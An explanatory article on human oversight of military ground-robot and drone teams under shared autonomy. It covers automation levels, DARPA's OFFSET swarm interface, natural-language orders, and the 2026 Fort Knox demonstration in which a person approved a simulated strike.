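# Teams of ground robots and drones under shared autonomy: what joint military demonstrations showed about human oversight

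## What is shared autonomy in a team of ground robots and drones?

In shared autonomy, software performs some functions of a mission and people perform or authorise the others. The military teams that use it combine ground robots (uncrewed ground vehicles, or UGVs) with drones (uncrewed aircraft, or UAVs). Either may run on its own software or under a person's remote control. A typical team searches a village, patrols the edge of an airfield or looks for the source of a chemical leak. The machines find their own way and share what they detect with one another, while a few people set the task, watch the results and make any decisions about using force.

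### Why pair ground robots with drones

A drone moves fast, sees far and flies over obstacles, but it lifts little and soon has to land. A ground robot carries heavier sensors, computers or weapons, works for hours and can inspect an object from a metre away, but it is slow, and a fence, a ditch or soft ground may stop it. *Air-Ground Collaboration for Language-Specified Missions in Unknown Environments* (Cladera, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2025) adds that a drone flying high can relay radio messages between robots separated by hills or buildings.

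The drone therefore tends to survey the area before the ground robot goes in. *Autonomous Air-Ground Vehicle Operations Optimization in Hazardous Environments* (2025) cites radiation work in which Lazna and colleagues had drones map an area and take preliminary readings, then sent ground robots to locate the source precisely. Aerial views also help ground robots drive, because holes and ditches are hard to see from a camera near the ground. *UAV-Assisted Self-Supervised Terrain Awareness for Off-Road Navigation* (2024) cites early experiments by Stentz and colleagues showing that aerial data gave ground vehicles safer routes around these hazards.

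Cladera's group, from the University of Pennsylvania and the US Army Research Laboratory, measured how much a drone's map helps a ground robot. They told the robot in plain English to triage a chemical spill about 100 metres away in a given direction. They did not mention barrels, so a language model in the robot's planning software had to infer that it should look for barrels and people. Working alone and without a map, the robot failed in all three runs. It succeeded in five of six runs with a map that a drone built during the mission, and in all three with a full map made beforehand from satellite images. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the satellite result suggests that the robot needed a map, whatever its source. A drone can provide one where nobody has surveyed the area recently.

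Ground vehicles can also support drones by carrying them. Wills, Ciccimaro and colleagues (2009), in *Joint Collaborative Technology Experiment*, simulated the defence of an airfield against small armed groups on foot. Without the new equipment, a drone flying from the base could spend 1 hour 6 minutes of every eight-hour period over an area seven kilometres away. When a ground vehicle parked forward of the base and refuelled the drone there, this rose to six hours. The share of simulated attacks that did no damage rose from 9% to 87%. Most of that gain came from the forward position, because the same equipment kept at the base raised the share to only 21%.

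The drawback of this arrangement is that each machine depends on the other's timetable. Mondal, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Aerial–Ground Vehicle Collaboration*, studied a drone that has to meet a slow, road-bound ground robot to recharge. In simulation, they limited the drone to 90 seconds in the air, then added gusts and GPS errors and made it fly 15% slower than planned. Of the sorties planned to last more than 80 seconds, 83% overran the limit. Software that dropped stops from the route or picked a new meeting place cut this to 20%. If no meeting place remained within reach, the software would land the drone where it was and send the ground robot to it. The software made all these corrections without waiting for a person, and margins of ten seconds probably left too little time to wait for one.

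### From steering to supervising

Teleoperation is the older way to use a robot, in which a person continuously drives or flies one vehicle remotely. Sheridan (1989), an engineer who wrote much of the early theory of remote control, described it as extending human sensing and manipulation through a communication link to artificial sensors and actuators. Teleoperation lets a person use their judgement to guide every movement, but each vehicle requires one person's full attention and a radio link good enough for remote control.

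In supervisory control, a person sets goals for a machine instead of steering it continuously. The supervisor plans the task, instructs the machine, monitors it, diagnoses problems and takes over if necessary. One person can then look after several machines, at least while they work as expected. The National Research Council's *Research Needs for Human Factors* (1983) had already identified the drawback, that such jobs combine "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Teams under shared autonomy usually mix supervisory control with manual steering, so an operator supervises most of the time and steers one vehicle by hand when it reaches something difficult.

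Military writing more often describes the human role by its place in a "loop". With a human in the loop, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can stop it in time. If the person fails to respond, for example because they are distracted or the radio is dead, the action is blocked with a human in the loop but goes ahead with a human on the loop.

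Terms like "human-in-the-loop" apply to a robot's individual actions. A robot can steer without human involvement but need a person's approval to fire its gun, so calling the whole robot "human-in-the-loop" doesn't specify which actions a person approves. Aviation has had the same debate about pilots and autopilots. An article on SKYbrary, an online flight-safety library, concludes that staying in the loop is not a binary choice and that the real debate is about the level of automation.

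### The ten levels and the four stages

The idea of levels of automation comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms and set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. The table paraphrases the scale as Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) restated it in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The table's right-hand column adds related terms such as "human in the loop".

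| Level | What the computer does | Place of the human |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person decides and acts | In the loop |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | In the loop |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | In the loop |
| 4 | Suggests one option | In the loop |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | In the loop |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts | On the loop |
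| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Out of the loop |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Out of the loop |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it selects the event for reporting | Out of the loop |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Out of the loop |

For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most, because the system then acts unless a human stops it, instead of waiting for approval. From level 7 upwards, the levels correspond less closely to whether a human is in, on or out of the loop. If a robot sets off on a two-kilometre drive and then reports it, a supervisor still has several minutes to call it back, and so is on the loop for most of the drive. A supervisor who learns of a shot after it is fired has no such chance, because a bullet can't be called back.

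Parasuraman and colleagues also saw that a single level of automation was too coarse to describe even one machine. They divided the work into four stages, each of which can have its own level: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A radar system might collect and analyse signals without help but leave the choice of response entirely to an officer. They also noted that automation changes human work rather than simply reducing it, and can create new demands for coordination.

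A single level of autonomy describes a team even less well than it describes one vehicle, because each vehicle can operate at a different level. The drone may fly itself while a person steers the ground robot. Levels also change during a mission, as when an operator takes over a vehicle that has got stuck. And the level doesn't specify how long the person had to decide or what was on the screen, so level 5 covers both a considered approval after ten minutes and a reflexive one after two seconds.

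Researchers have grown wary of the scales too. In expert commentaries quoted in EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Sheridan himself argued that a science of dividing functions between people and automation "may be an unachievable objective", and that design would still depend largely on experience and trial and error. The levels are still a convenient shorthand if each number is paired with a named function.

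### Five functions, and a patrol to try them on

Five functions cover most of what a mixed team does on a military mission. Movement means choosing a route and driving or flying it. Detection means finding objects and classifying them, for instance as a person, a truck or a barrel. Task division means deciding which robot does what, and when. Target selection means deciding which of the detected objects, if any, the team should attack. Engagement means using force against a selected target.

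In a hypothetical patrol, a platoon wants to check a farm at the end of a valley before its trucks use the road. It sends two drones and two ground robots, one of them armed with a machine gun, and one operator directs all four from a vehicle two kilometres back.

| Function | What happens on the patrol | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | The operator marks the farm on a map; the software picks the routes, follows them and displays every change after making it | 7 |
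| Detection | The software searches the video and displays only those objects that it scores above a set threshold | 9 |
| Division of tasks | One drone runs low on power; the software announces that the other will take over the barn, and sends it after 20 seconds unless the operator objects | 6 |
| Choice of target | Eleven people are in view; the software marks three as possibly armed, and the operator selects one of them or none | 3 |
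| Engagement | The software aims the gun at the person selected and fires only if the operator approves | 5 |

The average of the five levels is 6. Now exchange two of them, so that detection stands at 5 and engagement at 9. The operator confirms every sighting before it goes on the map, and the gun fires on its own and reports only some of its shots. The average is still 6. (The levels are ranks, so averaging them was never sound arithmetic, but a single "level of autonomy" for a whole team is an average of this sort, whether or not anyone computes it.)

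Detection has the highest level in the table, and it determines which people and objects the operator sees. The operator selects from three people because the software left out the other eight, and a spade that it scored as a rifle appears on the screen as a possible rifle. Such errors are common. When Cladera and colleagues checked their drone's detections by hand on two flights, between 15% and 18% were false, not counting objects the drone missed. A person who approves each shot is in the loop for engagement but depends on functions that ran without anyone in the loop. This is one reason the debate over such weapons focuses on meaningful human control, the demand that people keep enough understanding, time and power over the use of force to be accountable for it.

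Human oversight also depends on the radio link. If the link fails halfway through the patrol, engagement at level 5 stops because the team can't receive approval, but division of tasks at level 6 continues without a human on the loop because the team can't receive a veto.

### What makes a team "joint"

In American military usage, "joint" normally means that more than one service (army, navy, air force or marines) takes part. People also use the word for trials between countries, though "multinational" is clearer, and for projects in which companies or laboratories make their separate products work together. Each kind of cooperation has different obstacles. Services bring their own radios and control stations, countries add their own rules on force and secrecy, and companies often build control software that works only with their own machines.

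In the trial that Wills and colleagues describe, laboratories of the US Air Force, Navy and Army tested their machines together in October 2008 on an unused runway at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida. The machines were two armed patrol robots, a remotely driven military truck with a small helicopter drone on its back, and a larger helicopter drone that relayed radio traffic to operators four miles away. In the main scenario, one patrol robot detected an intruder but had no clear line of fire. It sent the intruder's position through the control software to the second robot, which simulated an attack.

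All the vehicles used one message standard, and one type of control station could display them all at once but control only one at a time. Three operators at three stations ran three ground robots and a drone, which is close to one person per machine. The engineers had also written messages that let a robot recruit others to its mission, but they ran out of time and money before they could add these to every vehicle. The control station therefore served as team leader and sent all the commands, so people still did most of the work of dividing up tasks. In the most visible failure, radio interference made it unsafe to fly both drones at once, and the organisers had to split the demonstration in two.

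### Where the idea stood in 2015

Seven years later, the US Marine Corps tried to hand over that function in a project called Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC). *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration concept of operations* (Rice, Keim and Chhabra, 2015) starts from a concern about the mental load that new technology places on small Marine units. Robots that each need a pilot would add to that load.

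A test at Carnegie Mellon University in late February 2015 used a small ground robot and a six-rotor drone that rode on its back. Lieutenant Colonel James Richardson described the test to Defense One for its article *Marines Testing Piggyback Hunter Drones*. The Marines gave the pair an object to find and photograph, and the ground robot eventually found it and sent the picture. The testers then hid the object where the ground robot could not find it, and the software, without an order from anyone, launched the drone to look for it. The two machines also built and shared a three-dimensional map.

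Software therefore handled movement, detection and the division of tasks. People had chosen the object of the search beforehand, a green marker attached to a clipboard, and there was no weapon. Defense One called the operator "in the loop", although he watched without giving guidance, which by the definitions above puts him on the loop at most. Richardson hoped that later versions would pick a wanted man out of a crowd, a far harder problem in which a mistake would harm a bystander. He was an officer presenting his own project, and his account does not give the number of attempts or failures. Progress afterwards was slow. A U.S. Marine Corps photograph caption from April 2016, showing a patrol through an indoor simulated town at Quantico, still described the tests as conceptual. Spada and Franco (2018), in *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Command (UTACC) Command and Control (C2)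 Framework*, were still working out how such a team would fit into the chain of command.

Carnegie Mellon also took part in that year's other demonstration, with the helicopter maker Sikorsky, for an Army research centre. It was joint in that it combined the two organisations' products. Spice (2016) reports in *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and Aircraft Demonstrate New Collaborative Capabilities* that on 27 October 2015 an uncrewed Black Hawk helicopter picked up a ground robot at Sikorsky's flight centre in Florida, carried it along a 12-mile route, set it down and released it. The robot then drove itself for more than six miles, detected simulated chemical, biological and radiological hazards and sent its readings to a distant ground station. An operator could take over by teleoperation to examine a site more closely.

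The distances were far greater than a university building allows, and the aircraft was a full-size military helicopter. The teamwork was simpler than in the Marines' test, though. People had decided in advance that the helicopter would deliver the robot and the robot would then do the rest, so the software had few tasks to divide. Spice, who wrote the release for Carnegie Mellon's own press office, mentions no faults in a project that had taken 19 months.

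Neither demonstration involved choosing a target for attack or engaging one, functions that came up again in the US trials of 2025 and 2026. Researchers are still working on even the parts that worked in 2015. The aims of *Air–Ground Teamed Autonomy*, a programme at Texas A&M University's George H.W. Bush Combat Development Complex, include more robots per operator, coordinated take-off and landing of drones on ground vehicles, recovery from extreme terrain, and coping with unreliable communications.

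## How does one operator direct a mixed team?

One person cannot steer dozens of vehicles, so the operator of a large team gives orders to groups, and software turns each order into jobs for individual vehicles. The best-documented system of this kind is CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics). Raytheon BBN, Oregon State University and the software company SIFT built it for OFFSET, a programme that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2017 to 2021. OFFSET aimed to give small infantry units swarms of up to 250 drones and ground robots for missions in cities.

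Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, count 139 drones and 44 ground robots in the CCAST team's fleet at the last field exercise, held in a mock town at Fort Campbell in November 2021. All were small and based on commercial products, and the most expensive cost about $3,900. A single swarm commander normally directed them, although a crew outdoors changed batteries and watched for accidents.

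The commander sent orders to a central program called the dispatcher, which passed instructions to the vehicles over an LTE network, the technology behind 4G mobile phones. Each vehicle then planned its own route. It reported its position, findings and faults back through the dispatcher to the commander's map.

### Plays on a virtual map

*Immersive Interaction Interface (I3)* (Walker, Hamell and colleagues, 2023) describes how the commander looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town through a virtual-reality headset. Engineers built the model from elevation data, building outlines and a detailed reconstruction from photographs, often only a few days old. One hand controller moved, turned or enlarged the model, and the other selected things in it. At Fort Campbell the commander worked in a room with no view of the vehicles and could hear the drones but not the ground robots, so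 the model was the main source of information about the team.

The commander's basic order was a play, which OFFSET called a tactic. The idea comes from Playbook, which Miller and colleagues had modelled on team sports as a way to control several machines. A coach who calls a play fixes its purpose and outline, and the players work out the details. An operator using Playbook could likewise specify as much or as little as they wanted, and software filled in the rest within the play's limits. OFFSET's plays were narrower than Playbook's and included surveying a building, surrounding it, exploring its interior and patrolling a road.

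Some plays combined several smaller ones in sequence. In a "coordinated engagement", vehicles surrounded a point, descended and tried to neutralise a hazard there. The hazards were printed tags, some with Bluetooth beacons, and a vehicle neutralised one by exchanging radio signals with it. A commander authorised all three steps with one order.

Walker and colleagues explain the advantage of plays using computer scientists' notation for the running time of programs. If an operator steers n robots separately, the work is O(n), meaning that twice as many robots take twice as much work. If the operator must also coordinate every robot with every other, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs to manage, and the work grows roughly with n², or O(n²). Five robots make 10 pairs, and 100 robots make 4,950. Swarm control aims for something closer to O(1), where ordering a patrol takes the same effort for fifty vehicles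 as for five, as long as no vehicle needs individual attention.

I3 came closest to this with its shortcut, or "play", for surveying a building. The commander clicked on the building, then on the play, and five drones set off. Software supplied default settings, such as a maximum altitude. Julie Adams, one of the researchers, said in *Helping operators track bigger swarms*, an article in Uncrewed Systems, that a commander could select a play and "make minor adjustments to it".

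### How the dispatcher chooses vehicles

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe three ways to specify the vehicles for a play. The commander could list individual call signs, give a swarm label so that every vehicle sharing it would accept the order, or use a "wildcard" to let the dispatcher pick. Call signs gave the most control but took the longest, so commanders used wildcards whenever they could.

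For a wildcard order, the dispatcher looked for vehicles that had the right equipment, enough battery and no current job, then chose those nearest to the play's location. If it could not fill the play, it reported this to the commander.

CCAST's building survey used four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and a fifth with a downward-facing camera for the roof. A smaller, hypothetical survey shows how the same rule would work with a mixed team. It needs one drone with a forward-facing camera, one with a downward-facing camera and one ground robot to look through the doorway. Five vehicles are nearby, all with enough battery.

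| Vehicle | Equipment | Distance from building | Status | Dispatcher's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | Forward camera | 120 m | Free | Sends it to the walls |
| Drone B | Forward camera | 180 m | Free | Leaves it idle, because Drone A is nearer |
| Drone C | Downward camera | 240 m | Free | Sends it to the roof, because no other drone has this camera |
| Rover D | Ground robot | 40 m | On patrol | Passes over it, because it has a job |
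| Rover E | Ground robot | 150 m | Free | Sends it to the doorway |

The survey now has the only downward-facing camera and the last free ground robot. The published rule does not reserve any vehicles for later, although Walker and colleagues point out that a commander may want to keep some idle.

Each chosen vehicle then plans its own way to the building. CCAST used a rapidly exploring random tree, a method in which the vehicle's computer grows branching paths at random from its current position until one reaches the goal. The computer keeps revising the paths as the vehicle moves. Because the branches are random, vehicles that leave from the same place tend to find different paths. In the last exercise, a drone surveying a building climbed to a randomly assigned height between 25 and 50 metres, flew over the roofs and trees, and came down to within a few metres of the ground to inspect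 a wall. It then flew back to its launch point. Ground robots waited where they were after finishing a play.

In the hypothetical survey, the commander has chosen a building and a play. The commander has not decided:

- which three vehicles go, or that Drone B stays behind
- whether Rover D's patrol matters more than the survey
- which way Rover E drives, or how high the drones fly
- how close Drone A gets to each wall
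- which objects the software recognises and reports
- when a drone with a falling battery gives up and flies home

Engineers had made some of these decisions in general terms when they wrote the allocation rule, the default settings and the battery limit, before anyone knew which building the commander would pick. The division of tasks here is at about level 7 on the ten-level scale of automation, because the dispatcher acts and the map then displays what it did. The commander can cancel the play only after the order has gone out.

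The rule also depends on accurate information about each vehicle. If Drone A has a fault that produces no error message, the dispatcher will keep choosing it whenever it is nearest. Walker and colleagues found that some vehicles developed such faults in the field. Commanders could infer the faults from the vehicles' earlier behaviour, but the dispatcher could not detect them, so commanders went back to using call signs to pick vehicles that they knew worked.

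The team added simulated vehicles to the real ones to test the system with a larger swarm, and this caused a different kind of mistake. The dispatcher treated both alike, but some objectives required a real vehicle, so the commander had to check by hand that the dispatcher had sent one. The safety crew also could not tell how many drones to expect in the air. The engineers eventually decided that the map had to clearly distinguish real vehicles from simulated ones.

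### Mission phases that wait for a signal

Before a mission, the team wrote a plan that grouped plays into phases, and ideally tried it in simulation, so commanders did not have to invent every order on the spot. Typically, the first phase was to survey the town, the second was to locate a "high-value target" using the survey results, and the third was to secure that target. The plan appeared above the commander's map as a tree of white discs, each standing for one or more plays. A red button with a raised cover kept a branch of the tree from starting until the commander pressed the button.

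The first phase often had a separate button for each district, which reduced the risk that drones would collide on their way out or back. One press could send groups of drones to several buildings. Walker and colleagues compare the commander at this stage to a conductor, who sets the timing while others play the notes.

A button of this kind puts a human in the loop for the start of a phase but not for each action within it. The commander's control depends on where the planners put the buttons. Plays could also start automatically at the beginning of the mission, when an earlier play succeeded or failed, or on a signal from software. A plan with one button at the start and automatic steps after it would still require a human signal, but the commander would be approving the last phase before the first had found anything.

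Later buttons are more useful because the commander has seen the results of the earlier phases. The commander still had to decide whether the survey had found enough to justify the next phase. I3 helped a little with that decision. When the commander pointed at a disc, the map highlighted the vehicles and places its plays involved.

### Reports and failures

When the commander pointed at a vehicle, I3 displayed its type, equipment, battery, radio strength, current play and planned route. Vehicle counts stayed in view at the top of the headset display, and side panels listed the plays in progress and the known hazards. A synthetic voice announced problems in phrases such as "Surveil failed", but commanders often ignored the audio because they were also talking to colleagues in a noisy room.

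Some plays failed without an alert. A vehicle might lose its connection, get stuck or develop a software fault. It might also be "double-tasked", with a new order queued behind a more important one, so the new play seemed to have failed when it was only waiting. The engineers made each vehicle's queue visible and put warning icons over vehicles whose data suggested a fault.

As failures mounted during a mission, commanders gave fewer orders to groups and more to single vehicles, sometimes one waypoint at a time. This took more time, and commanders saw less of the town in the headset because they had to move in close to the model to select a single vehicle. Walker and colleagues concluded that they had probably designed the system in the wrong order. They recommend building good controls for single vehicles first, and adding group orders as the automation becomes more reliable.

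The group orders became more useful over the programme. Commanders issued 147 plays per shift in the final exercise, compared with 33 in the previous one. The team thinks this was most likely because it had improved the mission plans and the shortcut menu. It is hard to be sure, because the final exercise also used a bigger fleet and lasted longer, which gave the team more time to refine its procedures. The number of plays is also an imperfect measure of success, since repeating a failed survey increases it.

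### Gestures, tablets and waypoints

Northrop Grumman led the other OFFSET team, whose system Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) describe in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*. The system also used plays, but the operator gave them by gesture, using the same gestures on a laptop, touchscreen or headset. In the final exercise, one user controlled 84 aircraft and 90 ground robots. These numbers come from the company's own engineers and don't measure how well the vehicles followed orders. DARPA's *OFFSET swarms take flight* also lists sketch tablets and mobile phones among the interfaces at that exercise. Plays therefore don't depend on virtual reality, although a phone has much less room to display what several dozen vehicles are doing.

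MITRE's *Intuitive Control of Robotic Systems Could Revolutionize Combat* describes a smaller demonstration that the non-profit research organisation ran during the pandemic. A developer at home used a tablet interface to direct three robots in Virginia. One drone found a "threat", a person confirmed it through the interface, and another drone and a ground robot went to intercept it. The interface displayed each robot's position and status, but the developer still relied on people in the field to tell her when the robots were misbehaving.

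Waypoint tasking is simpler than calling plays. The operator marks points on a map, and the vehicle finds its way from one to the next. To survey the building in the example above, an operator might mark four points for each of three vehicles, or 12 in all, whereas CCAST's shortcut takes two clicks. But waypoints let the operator choose every vehicle and its rough path.

Soldiers still do this sort of route planning. According to Military Times' *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight* (2026), soldiers at Fort Bragg planned flight routes for small Bumblebee drones during Project Sandhills 2.0, a trial of uncrewed systems for breaching obstacles. For ground vehicles, the difficult part is driving between the points. The start-up Overland AI makes software for autonomous ground vehicles, and the U.S. Army's *Army partnerships prepare academia for industry success in ground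 autonomy* (2026) reports a joint field experiment with the company in June 2024.

With better driving software, an operator can give broader orders. RACER, a DARPA programme for fast off-road driving, demonstrated a pack of four ground vehicles at Fort Knox in mid-October 2026. As Tom's Hardware reports in *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, the operator received a tip and some satellite images and sent the pack to search an area. One vehicle scouted ahead while the other three waited. DARPA's technical adviser, Jason Gregory, said that all the movement and detection were autonomous and that a human had to approve any shot.

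It's unclear from either statement who divided up the work. The operator may have named the scout, the software may have picked it, or the engineers may have fixed the roles before the demonstration. CCAST's allocation rule is public, so anyone can work through it as in the table above. Without a published rule for RACER, an outsider can't tell whether the operator directed a team or started a rehearsed sequence.

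### Orders in plain language

Plays and waypoints both require operators to learn the system's own way of giving orders. The Army Research Laboratory has tried for years to let soldiers use ordinary language instead. The practical reason, according to Lopez (2017) in *Army teaching robots to understand language*, is that a soldier who steers a robot by hand has to put down a weapon and pick up a controller, and a second soldier may have to stand guard, so one robot can take two people out of a fight.

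Stuart Young, a researcher at the laboratory, told Lopez that the robot would need to hold a conversation. If a soldier says "go to that building", the robot should be able to ask which one, and the soldier can answer "the tall one". CCAST's commander never had this problem because clicking on a building identified it. Speech is quicker when the speaker and listener are looking at the same thing, but a robot may see the street from a different position or not see it at all.

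By August 2026 the laboratory was applying the idea to whole teams. ExecutiveGov, a news site that covers US government technology, reports that on 27 August the laboratory presented technologies that let an operator direct air and ground teams with natural-language commands. The technologies also interpret the operator's intent and share information through "semantic maps", which record what objects are and where they are. The team can act on an order such as "check the truck behind the barn" only if the map contains both a truck and a barn.

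Public claims vary about how well robots understand natural language. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy*, from April 2025, describes the laboratory's robots as "capable of understanding and responding to natural language". Slides from JHU/APL, the applied physics laboratory of Johns Hopkins University, describe its own prototypes more cautiously, as having "limited natural-language interaction". One method in the slides, ConceptAgent, ties an order to objects the robots have perceived and actions they can take. Two others, FLEET and SCLPlan, add formal planning, in which software checks each step against explicit rules. Such a check can catch a plan that sends a ground robot over a wall, but not a feasible plan for the wrong building.

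When an operator speaks an order in plain language, speech software may get the words wrong, or a language model may pick the wrong object. The model may also pick the right object but do something with it that the operator didn't intend.

CCAST's designers had expected operators to rely heavily on speech, using code words from the NATO alphabet for groups and a fixed word order of subject, verb and object. Poor microphones, ageing software and noisy rooms made recognition so unreliable that the designers abandoned speech. They kept the fixed word order in the menus, where it served as a checklist of what a command had to contain. The dispatcher rejected any command with a part missing, whereas a language model may fill the gap with a guess.

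It is much less clear how often these systems misread orders. Walker and colleagues describe the speech failures without counting them, and ExecutiveGov's report on the August event gives no error rate. The closest evidence is the chemical-spill test by Cladera's group, whose ground robot took its order in plain English. That test measured whether the robot completed the mission, so it would not distinguish a misread order from a poor map or a navigation fault. To measure misreading alone, researchers would have to compare each plan, before the robots moved, with what the speaker meant. Some test orders would need two plausible targets, because "the tall one" is easy to interpret when only one building is tall.

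Combining words with pointing can also reduce misreading. *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, published by DVIDS, describes COA-GPT, an experimental Army Research Laboratory planning tool that lets leaders draw on a shared map to make their intent clearer to the software. The Army tried it at Fort Irwin in July 2026. COA-GPT drafts plans for people and doesn't control robots, but a line drawn on a map would remove the same doubt about which building a soldier meant.

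### What the operator can and cannot see

CCAST's map received hundreds of updates a second, far more than a person could follow, so the developers had to decide in advance what to leave out. The map showed hostile figures and hazards at any distance, but showed non-combatants only when the commander moved in very close. A commander looking at the whole town could therefore see the known hostiles but not the civilians standing next to them. This was a reasonable way to reduce clutter in an exercise with printed tags, but in an armed team the same setting would hide civilians whom the team could hurt by mistake.

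The map also made uncertain information look exact. Satellite positioning could be wrong by up to 5 metres, enough to matter when a vehicle is beside a doorway. The map drew a ring around each hazard at its official range, but walls and reflections changed the real range unpredictably, and some vehicles stopped working at what looked like a safe distance. Commanders had to remember which reports to distrust. Walker and colleagues suggest resizing the rings as evidence comes in.

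*Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022) describes STOMP, another Raytheon BBN interface, which lists every detected object with the number of the ground robot that found it. An operator who knows that one robot has been unreliable can then discount its reports.

None of these displays records why someone gave an order. In one trial at Fort Campbell, two commanders shared the CCAST swarm. Each could see which plays the other had called but had to guess at their purpose, so they split the town in half and called out to each other before sending vehicles near the boundary. Similarly, someone who sees a line of waypoints leading to a barn can't tell from them why the barn matters. An order in plain language can include the reason, as in "check the barn before the trucks come through".

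An operator who gives orders in plain language can't see how the software has interpreted them. Engineers had defined and tested the command "survey Building 17" before the mission, but a language model has to interpret each new sentence during it. The software could display the vehicles, targets and routes it has chosen and wait for approval before any vehicle moves. The operator could then catch a misreading in time, but every order would take longer, and the operator would need to know the area well enough to notice that the software had chosen the wrong barn.

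## Which decisions did the US demonstrations hand to machines?

In the US demonstrations of 2025 and 2026, software did most of the driving and much of the searching, while people set the missions. In the Fort Knox demonstration, which is the best documented, a person also had to approve the attack. The organisers disclosed far less about whether people or software divided the work among the vehicles and chose which detected object to attack.

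### From a satellite tip to a simulated strike

DARPA held the Fort Knox test on 15 October 2026 at a firing range in Kentucky, using four ground vehicles from its RACER programme. Campbell and Slayton (2026), in *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets*, report that US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, requested the test. The command wanted to explore whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops and find the enemy at less risk to soldiers. Tom's Hardware attributes the request to European allies, probably by mistake. The organisers chose Fort Knox partly because its terrain could stand in for Europe's.

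OKDiario's *Cuatro vehículos autónomos de DARPA buscan objetivos solos en Fort Knox* describes the sequence of events most fully. The Spanish news site drew on an article that Eric Pilgrim wrote for the Army's website on 22 October.

1. The operator received a simulated warning of a threat, taken from satellite images, and assigned the mission to the four vehicles.
2. One vehicle drove along a track, searching for targets, while the other three waited behind.
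3. Halfway up a hill, the lead vehicle detected a possible target and stopped to wait for orders.
4. Two of the waiting vehicles drove up the track to cover it.
5. A simulated rocket hit a target on a nearby hill, about 300 yards (275 metres) away. A person had to approve the shot first.
6. As the lead vehicle reached the top of the hill, the fourth vehicle moved forward, which Tom's Hardware explains as a way to assess the scene.

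According to the Army, the whole system had never before run from a satellite image to vehicles on the ground. The team had tested separate parts and connections at the companies' own sites. The Fort Knox demonstration was an early integration test. The parts passed information to one another that day, but one demonstration can't establish how often they would do so.

Three of the four vehicles carried drones, and the lead vehicle's drone was in a closed box. The Army's photo captions identify the drones as single-use attack models from the arms company Anduril, mounted on vehicles from Overland AI. Neither OKDiario nor Tom's Hardware describes a drone flying. Tom's Hardware says only that, in a real operation, the lead vehicle's drone could have flown ahead for a better view or attacked from the air. These accounts suggest that the Fort Knox demonstration tested how four ground robots work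 together and that the drones were carried but not used.

It's also unclear what hit the target. OKDiario doesn't identify the vehicle that fired or confirm that anything left a launcher. The Army described the rocket as simulated, but one of its photographs shows a mock enemy vehicle damaged during the demonstration, and a caption that Campbell and Slayton reproduce calls the event a live-fire exercise. The rocket may have been a computer simulation, with a real explosive charge set off at the target for effect, but that is a guess.

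The three news accounts are not independent of one another, since all three quote Jason Gregory, a DARPA adviser. OKDiario relied on the Army's article and Tom's Hardware on a DARPA post, while Campbell and Slayton had their own quotation from Gregory. About two dozen military and government visitors watched the test, but OKDiario quotes none of them.

### Who did what at Fort Knox

An operator set the vehicles' general route by marking a grid over a passable corridor, and software on each vehicle chose the exact path using data from its sensors. Gregory said that the driving software had taken about five years to develop and that engineers could now load it onto any vehicle with sensors and electronic controls. Operators in a control room watched the movements and communications of all four vehicles. They were on the loop for movement if they could also stop a vehicle. OKDiario doesn't mention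 a stop command, though robots on a firing range would probably have one.

Software also detected and tracked targets. For each detection, the operator received a cropped image of what the robot had seen, so the operator could reject a false detection but had no obvious way to notice a missed one. The lead vehicle stopped when it detected something, so a false alarm would have held up the whole team until a person cleared it, while a missed target would have let the lead vehicle drive on towards the enemy.

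The accounts are least clear about who divided the tasks among the vehicles. An operator's order or a rehearsed plan seems more likely than a decision by the robots, though the evidence is thin. The lead vehicle stopped to wait for orders, so a person may have sent the two covering vehicles in the same set of orders. Gregory listed movement, detection and tracking as autonomous, but not the assignment of roles. If software had decided which vehicle should cover which, he would have had good reason to mention it, because it is a more impressive achievement than following a track. However, Campbell and Slayton write that the vehicles "coordinated a simulated attack", which suggests that software chose which one scouted, which two moved up and which stayed back.

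Target selection began before any vehicle moved, when a suspicious place was picked out of the satellite images. Campbell and Slayton write that "the system" used the images to help locate potential targets, which could mean image-recognition software, a human analyst or both. The warning was part of the scenario, so the test probably measured whether a location identified in an image could be sent to the vehicles, not whether anyone could find a hidden enemy in satellite images.

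Once the lead vehicle had found something, a person decided what to do about it. Gregory said the operator had full control over how to respond to anything the robots saw. This is around level 3 or 4 on the ten-level scale, where the computer offers one or a few options and the person decides. The decision may have been easy. OKDiario mentions no decoys, civilian figures or friendly troops on the hill, so there may have been no wrong target for the operator to approve. None of the three accounts says whether the target the rocket hit was the one that had made the lead vehicle stop.

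For engagement, Gregory said the vehicles "don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger", which is level 5, with a human in the loop. It is less clear whether a cropped image is an adequate basis for that decision.

The weapon also affects what an approval covers. A rocket crosses 275 metres in a second or two, so the scene barely changes between the operator's approval and impact. Campbell and Slayton describe another option, in which the operator decides whether to launch an explosive drone at whatever the vehicles have found. The drone might fly for several minutes, during which a civilian could walk up to the target or the target could drive away. Human control would then depend on whether the operator could watch the approach and call off the attack. Gregory's statement about the trigger would be true whether or not the operator could do this.

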